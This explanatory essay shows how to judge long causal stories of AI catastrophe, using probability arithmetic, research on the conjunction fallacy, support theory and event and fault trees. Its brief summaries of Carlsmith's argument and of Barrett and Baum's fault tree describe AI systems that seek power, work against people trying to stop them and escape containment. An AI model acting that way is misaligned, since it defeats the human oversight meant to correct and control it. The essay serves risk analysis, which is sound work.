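# How to judge a long causal story of AI catastrophe, from economic crisis to world war

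## What a multi-step catastrophe story claims

A multi-step catastrophe story describes a series of events that ends in disaster, with each event helping to cause the next. Writing about artificial intelligence (AI) contains many such stories. In one, AI wrecks an economy, the crisis unsettles governments, governments go to war, and the war grows into a world war. Readers can break a story like this into separate claims, look for evidence on each, and use that evidence to estimate how probable the disaster is. They can't check it as they would an account of past events.

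Planners call such an account a *scenario*. The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the United Nations climate panel, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, resting on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A couple who talk through what they would do if it rained on their outdoor wedding have made a scenario in this sense. They may well expect sunshine. (Some authors do mean theirs as a forecast, as with *AI 2027*, a detailed account of the next few years of AI.)

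Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces the method to Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who in the 1950s wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. They used these to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. Kahn later co-founded the Hudson Institute, whose *The Use of Scenarios* gives as typical subjects a crisis that could lead to war and the escalation of a small war into a larger one. These are also the last two steps of the AI story above, though the text is not about AI.

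### Chains, links and conditions

A *chain* is a story in which each event helps to cause the next, and a *link* is the step from one event to the next. For example, a traveler's alarm fails, so she misses her train, so she misses her flight. The step from the missed train to the missed flight is one link.

A *conjunctive* claim requires several things to all happen. The traveler misses her flight in this particular way only if the alarm fails, the train leaves without her, and no taxi gets her there in time. A *disjunctive* claim requires only one of several things. She misses the flight if she oversleeps, a crash blocks the highway, or her passport is at home. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains how the two structures affect probability in opposite ways. A disaster that needs every one of its conditions can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If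 any one condition is enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable of them. Real cases usually mix the two, so that a disaster happens if A and B both hold, or if C does.

The *conditional probability* of an event is its probability given that other events have happened. P(B|A) stands for "the probability of B, given A". The traveler might miss one flight in fifty overall, but one in two when she has missed her train.

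### The running example

Here is the opening story again, as three links with a date. By the end of 2035:

1. AI causes a severe economic crisis in several major economies.
2. That crisis causes a war between states that would not otherwise have happened.
3. That war becomes a world war.

A *world war* here means a war in which most great powers fight each other directly, in more than one region. A *great power* is one of the few states with the strongest armed forces and worldwide reach. Without the words "would not otherwise have happened", a war that was coming anyway, and merely broke out after the crisis, would count as a success for the story. The second link also allows for a war between small states, although work on advanced AI and war deals almost entirely with conflict between great powers, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026).

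The later part of this story, from economic crisis to war, can be told without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The next economic crisis could cause a global conflict. Here's why* (2018) starts from rising interest rates and collapsing asset prices. It then cites Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman's finding that long periods of economic distress have coincided with hostility toward minorities and foreign countries, and suggests that such attitudes can feed unrest, terrorism or war.

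*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) presents a version involving AI. The scenario is a thought experiment set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and AI-made disinformation has eroded public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. The blackouts set off economic crashes, the crashes feed riots, and governments absorbed in their own emergencies can no longer coordinate a response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars. That last step takes up one short sentence, which is enough to illustrate how harms might compound, but the scenario would need much more detail to give readers a reason to expect a world war.

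### Three questions that readers run together

A reader who finishes such a story may come away more worried about world war without being able to say which of these questions the story has helped to answer:

- Is the path possible?
- How likely is this exact path?
- How likely is the final event, by this path or any other?

The traveler's case shows how far apart the answers can be. Missing a flight because of a dead alarm and a missed train is obviously possible but rare, happening on perhaps one trip in five hundred. That figure tells her only that she misses flights at least that often. Counting every cause, including traffic and passport problems, she missed a flight on one trip in fifty.

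If each of the three links in the running example had a probability of one in ten, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the whole path would have a probability of one in a thousand. A world war by 2035 would have to be at least that likely, but it could be 0.2% or 20% likely, depending on border disputes, accidents and ambitions that play no part in the story. So neither refuting the story nor telling it vividly shows how likely a world war is.

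In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, but they write in the book's online *Resources for Part II* that it isn't a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible by itself, they say, yet after a few such choices the particular path has become very unlikely. They add that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, because many routes may lead to the same place. That argument is legitimate, but it is about all the routes together, so it needs its own support beyond a good description of one route.

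People who estimate the probability of the final event tend to leave out the steps leading to it. In September 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an article on the news site Axios, collected estimates of "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They ranged from 10–20% (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Hinton called such numbers wild guesses. The estimates are also hard to compare because some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control.

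Part of the confusion comes from the word "plausible". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that asked participants for extreme values of future outcomes, such as the number of deaths from further waves of coronavirus in the United Kingdom. One group gave extreme values they considered still "probable", another gave extreme values they considered still "plausible", and a third gave "surprising" ones. The values from the "probable" and "plausible" groups did not differ significantly, while those from the "surprising" group were more extreme. This evidence is indirect, because the task concerned numbers and not stories, but it suggests that when an author calls a path plausible and means only that it could happen, many readers will think it probably would.

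A story's sounding implausible is also weak evidence that it is false. As Hudson Institute puts it, "a man who knew no history might not believe any," since much of what has happened would have sounded absurd beforehand.

Even solid evidence can support a narrower claim than the one a reader wants to assess. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of possible routes to catastrophe, separates evidence that a harmful mechanism exists from evidence that it could lead to a permanent end. In the running example, good data on AI displacing workers would help a reader judge the first link but would be almost no help with the third.

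### The arithmetic of a chain

The probability of an exact path follows from the *chain rule*. Write A for the AI-caused crisis, B for the war it causes, and C for that war becoming a world war. Then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Each factor is the chance of one step, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The traveler's alarm fails on one trip in a hundred. When it fails, she misses the train four times in ten, and when both have happened, she misses the flight half the time. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.002, her one in five hundred. If she had used her overall rate of missed flights, one in fifty, as the last factor, her result would have been 25 times too low. Likewise, the third factor in the running example is the chance that this particular war becomes a world war, with several major economies already in crisis. It is easy to use the chance for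 a randomly chosen war by mistake.

The probability of the whole chain is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each link. If every link has the same conditional probability, the chain's probability is as follows.

| Probability of each link | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |

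Few people can tell by feel whether an event has a probability of 0.8 or 0.95, yet if every link in a five-link chain has that probability, the whole chain comes out at about 0.33 or 0.77. The chain has even odds when each link is at about 0.87. Errors in the same direction also multiply, so doubling the correct probability of each of three links makes the final estimate eight times too high.

The best-known use of the rule on AI is unstable in the same way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split one route to catastrophe into six premises, from "it will become possible to build AI systems that plan and understand power" to "humanity's loss of power to them will be an existential catastrophe". He gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together, these give about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.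 He treated this as a lower bound because the same kind of catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. With low-end and high-end values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and a year later his estimate had risen above 10%. Carlsmith also warned that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. Others call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy.

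His argument is conjunctive, meaning that every step has to hold. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* instead describes many ways things could go wrong, any one of which could be enough. Much of the difference between the two approaches lies in whether the author is estimating the probability of one route to catastrophe or of all of them, though it can look like a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

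### Why people write them anyway

People usually write out a detailed path to catastrophe because critics ask for one, even though any such path is nearly always improbable. Hundreds of scientists and developers have warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and many people respond with "But how?" Critch and Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer that question. They argue that people cannot work together to prevent an outcome that seems too outlandish to mention, so somebody has to describe it.

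One taxonomy sorts every possible *omnicide*, an event that kills all or almost all humans, by whether it was intended and by whom. It has five categories: unintentional omnicide, and omnicide intended by a state, by another institution such as a company, by individuals, or by an AI. Any omnicide must fall into at least one category, and each category comes with a story. In the unintentional story, robots gradually become the main producers, consumers and voters. Farmland gives way to solar panels because machines don't need food, and most people starve although no one set out to kill them.

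Critch and Tsimerman defined the five categories to cover every case, just as "indoors or outdoors" covers every place a person could be. That doesn't show how much falls into each category. The stories in the categories show that a path to catastrophe exists, and Critch and Tsimerman offer them as possibilities that people can still avoid.

Other authors lay out the steps for practical reasons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps six kinds of AI risk, including geopolitical risk, step by step from the first hazard to the final harm, to find the points where someone could intervene. This is useful even if the exact path is very unlikely, because a safeguard at one step may block many other paths that run through it. Hudson Institute adds that writing a scenario forces an analyst to deal with details that are easy to avoid in the abstract,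 and that invented cases can partly make up for a shortage of real ones.

### Chains that nobody plans

In some catastrophe stories an agent is pursuing a goal, and in others no one is directing events. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to resist cleanup. The AI systems in his argument make plans and would work against people who tried to stop them.

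In the running example, nobody is aiming at a world war and arranging the earlier steps to get there. Individual steps may still involve planning, since a government can decide on war for its own reasons, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario someone must have organized the cyberattack.

A catastrophe can involve intent to kill without anyone having planned the whole path to it. In the 2025 taxonomy's story about states, automation makes countries less dependent on trade, they grow more suspicious of each other, and they use fleets of armed drones with fixed rules for retaliation to guard their borders. One violation sets off another until the fighting is global. Although no government wanted that war, Critch and Tsimerman classify it as intentional killing because someone meant to kill somebody at the start, much as homicide law treats a murder that also kills bystanders. They would presumably classify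 the running example the same way if its world war killed nearly everyone, even though nobody planned that chain of events.

Whether an agent is trying to cause the catastrophe affects how to calculate its probability. An agent whose first attempt fails can try another route, so the probability of one written-down plan may badly understate the agent's chance of success. But if an economic crisis passes without a war, that path is over, and no one is waiting to restart it. Many people will also be working to break the chain, including central bankers, diplomats and voters who oppose war. P(B|A), the probability that the crisis leads to war, should already account for their efforts.

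## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Adding a step to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but it often makes the story more convincing. A bare claim that there will be a world war by 2035 leaves the reader wondering why. The three-link chain gives a reason, which is easy to mistake for evidence. Psychologists have studied this mistake since the 1970s, mostly as the *conjunction fallacy*, which means judging it more probable that two things are both true than that one of them is.

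### Linda, the flood and the forecasters

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known example in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, majored in philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most students (85%) chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

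Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a description fits and report the fit as a probability. A separate group of students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical person each one described, and their average ranking almost perfectly matched the ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to spot. When the two statements appeared in a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science made the error about as often as novices (85% against 89%). When the comparison was clear, 36% of graduate students who had taken statistics courses still made the error.

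A chain story relies more on causes than on resemblance, but causes produce the same error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Of these students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. In another version, Mr. F. had had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55, which removed the causal link. The error rate fell to 29%.

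Their experiments on predictions are the most similar to the running example. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in 1983. Half estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

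Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the combination of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations.

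Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a story contains a cause and an effect, people find it natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, and the answer raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. Suppose a severe AI-caused crisis had a 10% chance of happening and, if it happened, a 10% chance of leading to war. The chance of both would be 1%, so a reader who answered with only the second figure would be ten times too high.

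These results don't show how common the error is in everyday life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to bring it out. The results also don't show whether the forecasters overestimated the probability of the invasion story, underestimated the probability of the diplomatic break alone, or both.

### Counting the cost of each detail

None of the forecasters saw both versions, so none could have noticed the contradiction. In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they should have been alarmed by the word "and" and given the prediction a lower probability because of it. He thinks people tend to average the claims in a story, so that a believable one makes up for an unbelievable one, when they should be adding up the improbabilities. He measures these in bits, each of which halves the probability. A claim with a probability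 of 1/2 adds one bit and a claim with a probability of 1/16 adds four, so the pair has five bits of improbability, or one chance in 32.

The probability of each step in a causal chain depends on the steps before it, so a detail that is nearly certain given those steps barely lowers the probability of the whole story. For example, a story in which share prices fall during a severe economic crisis is almost as probable as a story with just the crisis.

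Yudkowsky also recommends asking separately how anyone knows each detail. His example is a story about a future war fought with nanotechnology, in which China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement and an arms race follows. How does anyone know that it will be China? There may be an answer, but support for other parts of the story doesn't provide one.

### Support theory

Splitting a general possibility into parts is called *unpacking*. People also tend to judge the parts as more probable in total than the whole, which is called *subadditivity*. In one experiment, participants put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73% for the same deaths.

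Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by attaching probability judgments to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, then

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

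Unpacking A into separate possibilities can raise its support, because the list reminds people of cases they would have overlooked. Unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A, because it raises the support for B in the same way.

Suppose "a world war by 2035" has a support of 1 and "no world war by 2035" has a support of 9. The judged probability of a world war is then 1/10, or 10%. If someone instead describes the war as "a world war growing out of an economic crisis, a border dispute, an accident or anything else", its support might rise to 2. The judged probability becomes 2/11, or 18%, though the world is no more dangerous. Suppose the reader then also lists ways in which peace might last, such as leaders backing down or allies refusing to join. If this doubles the support for peace to 18, the estimate returns to 10%.

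A catastrophe story can lead people to overestimate the probability of the path it describes and underestimate the probability of the paths it leaves out. Experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail, have found that people similarly neglect whatever the diagram omits. People also tend to give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give the whole, which is called subadditivity. Tversky and Koehler found less of it when people estimated frequencies than when they estimated probabilities.

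### Experts unpack the Cuban missile crisis

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, tested whether unpacking would change how experts saw the past. One of the events they used was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The experts knew that the crisis had ended peacefully.

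The experts drew two curves. For the *inevitability curve*, they started from the end of the crisis, when a peaceful outcome had become certain, and worked backward, estimating the probability on each earlier day that the crisis would end peacefully. For the *impossibility curve*, they started from the moment when every more violent ending had become impossible and estimated the probability of such an ending on each earlier day. Since the crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, the two probabilities for any given day should add up to 1.

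Some experts first unpacked the violent endings by considering separately, for example, fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it, or a conventional war and a nuclear one. Unpacking had the strongest effect on experts with a low *need for closure*, the personality trait of wanting definite answers and disliking ambiguity. After unpacking, their probabilities of peace and war added up to more than 1, and to more than the total in a control group.

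The second subject was the rise of the West. Experts judged when Western dominance of the world became inevitable and when every alternative became impossible. Here too, unpacking the alternatives led them to give probabilities that added up to more than 1. The Cuban crisis lasted days and depended on a few people's decisions, while the rise of the West took centuries, so the effect isn't limited to sudden crises.

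Open-mindedness usually helps forecasters, but here it made experts more likely to be swayed by unpacking the alternatives. Experts with a high need for closure changed their judgments less when they did this. Their weakness was rejecting the idea that a small change could have undone an outcome that their favorite theory explained. Neither kind of expert had a reliable way of weighing alternatives.

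A sum above 100% shows that the judgments were inconsistent, but not which of them was too high. Suppose an expert put the probability of peace at 90% and the probability of violence at 30%. Dividing both by their sum, 120%, gives 75% and 25%, which add up to 100%. But this assumes that both numbers were inflated in the same proportion. The chance of violence would be 10% if the expert was right about peace, and 30% if the expert was right about violence.

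### Imagining and explaining

Readers can also become more confident in an outcome just by imagining how it would happen. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine that either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed this experiment and many like it. People who explain or imagine an outcome usually raise their estimate of its probability, even when someone else chose the outcome. Koehler argues that the task requires them to treat the outcome as true for a while. He says they then notice evidence that fits it and read unclear evidence in its favor, and they still partly see the question this way when they estimate the probability. Explaining why a different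 outcome might occur tends to weaken the effect.

Some scenarios are written as reports from the future. The Citrini memo of 2026, for instance, describes an AI-driven economic slump as though it had already happened. A reader who works out how one event led to the next is doing something close to Koehler's explanation task. Writing a scenario probably has a stronger effect than reading one, since the author has to invent the explanation.

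### Are people really making a mistake?

Critics have argued that the participants in these experiments reasonably interpreted the question differently from how the experimenters intended. They may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist" because it was printed next to "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by rewording the first statement to make clear that it applied whether or not Linda was a feminist. The error rate dropped but was still 57%. The objection is even weaker for the forecasters. As Yudkowsky points out in another essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, those who judged the diplomatic break saw no mention of Poland, so they can't have read the question as "a break but no invasion".

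The word "probability" is a bigger problem. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that people expect the information they receive to be relevant. Linda's description would be useless for comparing the two statements if "probable" had its mathematical meaning, so people look for another one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word. Fifteen of the students made the usual error. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". In a second study, some students first judged how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them another use for the description. Of these students, 59% made the error, compared with 88% of those who hadn't judged typicality first.

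This objection holds for much of the Linda result. Somebody who calls the feminist bank teller "more probable" may mean that she is a more believable character, and somebody who calls a war scenario "quite probable" may mean that it is coherent. But the objection doesn't explain the flood and forecaster results, since both groups answered in percentages. It also doesn't explain a betting experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which the word "probability" never appeared. They offered students $25 if the sequence of colors they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. Among students playing for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, presumably because it had more green.

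People are much less likely to judge a combination more probable than one of its parts when they are asked for counts instead of probabilities. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what *percentage* of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked *how many of 100* men fitted each description, only 25% did. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave 20 students a version of the Linda problem about 200 women, and none made the error.

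Kahneman replied that these students could see both groups at once and notice that one contained the other. He and Hertwig then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to a single target group. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who was either, just as "friends and colleagues" can include people who are only one or the other. He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that it would make the error disappear, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

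They were each right some of the time, depending on whether participants also judged "filler" groups such as high school teachers. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test without fillers on 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates.

| Women out of 100 like Linda | 2001, one filler | 2001, no fillers | 2001, five fillers | 2021, no fillers |
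|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001 the clearer phrase removed the error only when there were no fillers. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one of several factors, and Kahneman accepted that people overcame the influence of resemblance in some conditions. The larger 2021 experiment contradicted Hertwig on the disputed point, because the error appeared without fillers and the two phrases gave nearly the same result. But Chandrashekar and colleagues found no error for a second character, James, a rebellious artistic type who might be a Republican. So the effect is real for Linda but depends heavily on the material.

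Counts therefore help most when the same person judges both the story and the bare outcome. Like the forecasters in Istanbul, someone reading a scenario normally sees only one of the two, the story, so they have to write out the question about the bare outcome themselves.

### When a story supplies real information

The forecasters have a better defense than any of these. Someone asked only about a diplomatic break might not think of any reason for one and so give it a tiny probability. Someone asked about Poland and a break has just learned of a reason. The second person knows more, so they could reasonably give a higher number without either person contradicting themselves.

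Tversky and Kahneman's own results are compatible with this. They found that adding a motive raised the judged probability of an action most reliably when the motive was plausible but people wouldn't have thought of it themselves, so that it told them something new. Their forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop along with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. That gap is smaller than the one for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest this is because anyone thinking about falling oil use thinks of prices anyway.

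The defense works for the individual forecaster, though it is weaker than it first looks. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so professional analysts had surely heard of a possible Soviet invasion, even if it didn't occur to them while filling in the form. The defense also doesn't apply to people who saw both statements together, as the students in the Linda and heart attack problems did.

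A reader who learns of a plausible new route to an event has good reason to raise their estimate for the event as a whole. If the Poland story persuades a forecaster that a break by that route has a probability of 0.47%, the forecaster must also raise their estimate for a break by any route to at least 0.47%. In the running example, a reader who had never considered that an AI-caused crisis might lead to war has good reason to raise their estimate of the overall probability of war.

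### Dismissing a story too quickly

The same habits can make a probability too low. Someone who judges by fit will reject a story because it resembles a film, although the resemblance is not evidence against it. Difficulty in imagining an event can also lower estimates of its probability. Sherman and colleagues (1985) had students read about a disease and imagine catching it. Imagining easily pictured symptoms raised the students' estimates of their own risk, but trying to imagine vague, hard-to-picture ones lowered the estimates. A war that starts through a tangle of loan defaults and alliance obligations may likewise seem less probable than it is because it is hard to visualize.

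Tversky and Kahneman add that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Their example is a careful plan, whose success is easy to picture but which can fail through many different mishaps, none of which seems worth worrying about. Peace between great powers might be like such a plan, so a reader who rejects ten war stories, each for a good reason, could still be wrong to feel safe.

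Hindsight makes this worse, because what happened looks more certain than it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred thought it had been more likely from the start than people who were told nothing did. A reader who thinks the Cuban missile crisis was bound to end peacefully will treat it as evidence that such crises are safe. Hindsight can also make a reader too quick to expect world war after the next slump, if they think the Depression of the 1930s was bound to end in one.

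Tetlock and Lebow argue that unpacking can correct this. Experts who spell out how the Cuban missile crisis might have ended in fighting become less sure that it had to end peacefully. But their probabilities then add up to more than 1, and nobody can check the result against the true probability of war in 1962. The sensible way to use unpacking is therefore to look for neglected possibilities first, then adjust the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

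### Signs that the story is doing the persuading

Simple checks can greatly reduce the error. In Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack problem, the error rate fell from 65% to 31% when students estimated the share of men over 55 before judging the combination. It fell to 11% when students also answered in counts out of 100. Training in probability has also made forecasters more accurate.

| Sign | Check |
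|---|---|
| The whole story seems likelier than one of its steps. | Write down a probability for each step before giving one for the whole. The whole can't be higher than the lowest of them. |
| A name, date or place has made the story more convincing. | Remove it. The probability should stay the same or go up. Then ask how the author could know that detail. |
| Each event seems to follow inevitably from the last. | List other things that could happen at that point, including nothing much, and make the probabilities add up to 100%. |
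| The war is easy to picture, but only by this route. | Estimate the chance of a world war by any route. It must be at least as high as the chance of the story. |
| Confidence has risen since reading, but no new fact explains it. | Spend as long explaining how the crisis could pass without a war, then estimate again. |
| The story seems silly, like the plot of a film. | Rewrite it in dull language and name the step that is improbable. If no step is, the objection is to the style. |
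| A past crisis seems bound to have ended as it did. | Describe two other ways it could have ended, and give all the endings probabilities that add up to 100%. |

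## Rewriting the story as claims that can be checked

Several of those checks need a probability for each step, and nobody can give one while the wording leaves room to argue about what happened. Here is an invented paragraph that tells the running example in the usual way:

> In the spring of 2031 an AI agent called Meridian puts half the accountants in London and New York out of work in six weeks. Panicked investors sell their bank shares, and by autumn the United States, Germany and Japan are in the worst slump in living memory. Angry voters in a large trading nation elect a nationalist, who seizes a disputed island from a smaller neighbor to distract them from the slump. Allies on both sides keep their promises, and by Christmas 2032 the great powers are fighting on three continents.

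### From paragraph to claims

The first step is to define the final event and its date. "World war by the end of 2035" is too vague, because people can disagree about which states are great powers and whether a clash between two warships counts. One option is to treat the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) as the great powers, and to require that at least three of them fight, with at least one on each side, in at least two regions. Someone else could add India or Japan, as long as they write the list down before estimating anything.

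The next step is to remove the details that make little difference to how likely the ending is, which here are Meridian, the accountants, the seasons and the island. The nationalist's election is harder to judge. If a frightened incumbent might also start the war, the election is only one of several routes to it and can be removed. If only a leader like the nationalist would start it, the election has to stay, however much it lowers the story's probability, because removing an unlikely step that the ending needs would only hide the story's weakness.

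The next step is to word each remaining link so that two people would later agree whether it happened. A good test is to apply the wording to past events. If "severe economic crisis" means only a 5% fall in output, the slump during the 2020 lockdowns counts, so an assessor who means a longer slump needs to say how long. Causes are harder to check because no statistic records whether AI caused a slump or whether a slump caused a war. It helps to split such a claim into an event that anyone can look up and a judgment about its cause, and to name in advance who will make that judgment.

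The fourth step is to name the mechanism that connects each pair of events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires an empirical or theoretical argument for every arrow in a pathway, and it isn't enough that two events occur together. A mechanism also gives the assessor more to look for. For example, if a leader starts a war to distract voters, the leader should already be in political trouble at home before the war.

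Finally, an assessor should list who could interrupt each link and ask whether each of them would have the time, the power and a reason to act. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for estimating catastrophic AI risks, defines a type of catastrophe story that contains at least one pivotal event, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. Looking for these events corrects a common fault in catastrophe stories, in which everyone who might stop the disaster stands by.

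After these steps, the paragraph looks like this:

> By the end of 2035:
>
> 1. Output in at least three of the world's ten largest economies stays 5% or more below its previous peak for a year. Most members of a panel named in advance judge that this would not have happened without AI.
> 2. A war then begins between two or more states and kills at least 1,000 people in battle within a year. Most of the panel judge that it would not have happened without the crisis.
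> 3. At least three permanent members of the Security Council fight in that war, with members on both sides, in at least two regions.

| Link | Mechanism | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| AI to crisis | People who lose their jobs stop spending and repaying loans, and banks fail. | Central banks that lend to the banks, and governments that support incomes |
| Crisis to war | A leader attacks a neighbor to distract voters. | Ministers and generals who object, and foreign mediators |
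| War to world war | Allies on both sides keep promises to fight. | Allies who send supplies instead of troops, and leaders who agree to a ceasefire |

The new version is duller but more probable, because it covers every story in which these three things happen, regardless of details such as the AI agent's name. Writing out the mechanisms also shows that half the accountants in two cities are far too few people for their job losses to cause a slump in three large economies. The first link needs much wider job losses or a different mechanism, such as a collapse in AI companies' share prices.

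### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts from a first event and branches wherever things could go differently, so unlike a list of links, it shows what happens when a link fails.

```
Does AI cause a severe economic crisis?
├─ No:  this path ends
└─ Yes: does the crisis cause a war between states?
        ├─ No:  crisis without a war
        └─ Yes: does that war become a world war?
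                ├─ No:  limited war
                └─ Yes: world war by this path
```

The branches at each fork have to cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 1. The tree has four endings, and the story describes only one of them. A crisis that begins in November 2035 leaves almost no time for the other two links, so the chance of a "yes" at the second fork depends partly on how early the crisis comes.

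A *fault tree* starts from the final event, called the *top event*, and works backward through the combinations of conditions that could produce it. AND gates join conditions that must all hold, and OR gates join conditions where any one is enough.

```
World war by the end of 2035
└─ OR
   ├─ World war by the path in the story
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ AI causes a severe economic crisis
   │     ├─ the crisis causes a war between states
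   │     └─ nobody stops that war from spreading
   └─ World war by any other path
```

The event tree is better for finding other consequences of an economic crisis, and the fault tree for finding other causes of a world war. An assessor who draws only the event tree will probably overlook the causes on the bottom line of the fault tree, which may account for most of the probability.

Each AND gate is also a disputable claim that the path fails if any one condition is missing, so a reader who can think of a way around a condition has found a mistake in the tree.

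### Trees in research on AI

Engineers use both kinds of tree in *probabilistic risk assessment*, a way of estimating how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. It became prominent during the Apollo program and is now standard in the nuclear industry.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied fault trees to AI early on. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by a *superintelligence*, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, which arises when an AI repeatedly improves itself. Six conditions sit below it, and all of them must hold:

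- Such a superintelligence is possible.
- People build the first self-improving AI.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

They also had to define the final event. For the model, they assumed that an AI's ability to dominate the world would not itself be a catastrophe, and that the AI would have to use that power to cause one. Other people would count humanity's loss of control as the catastrophe, and for them the last three conditions would be unnecessary.

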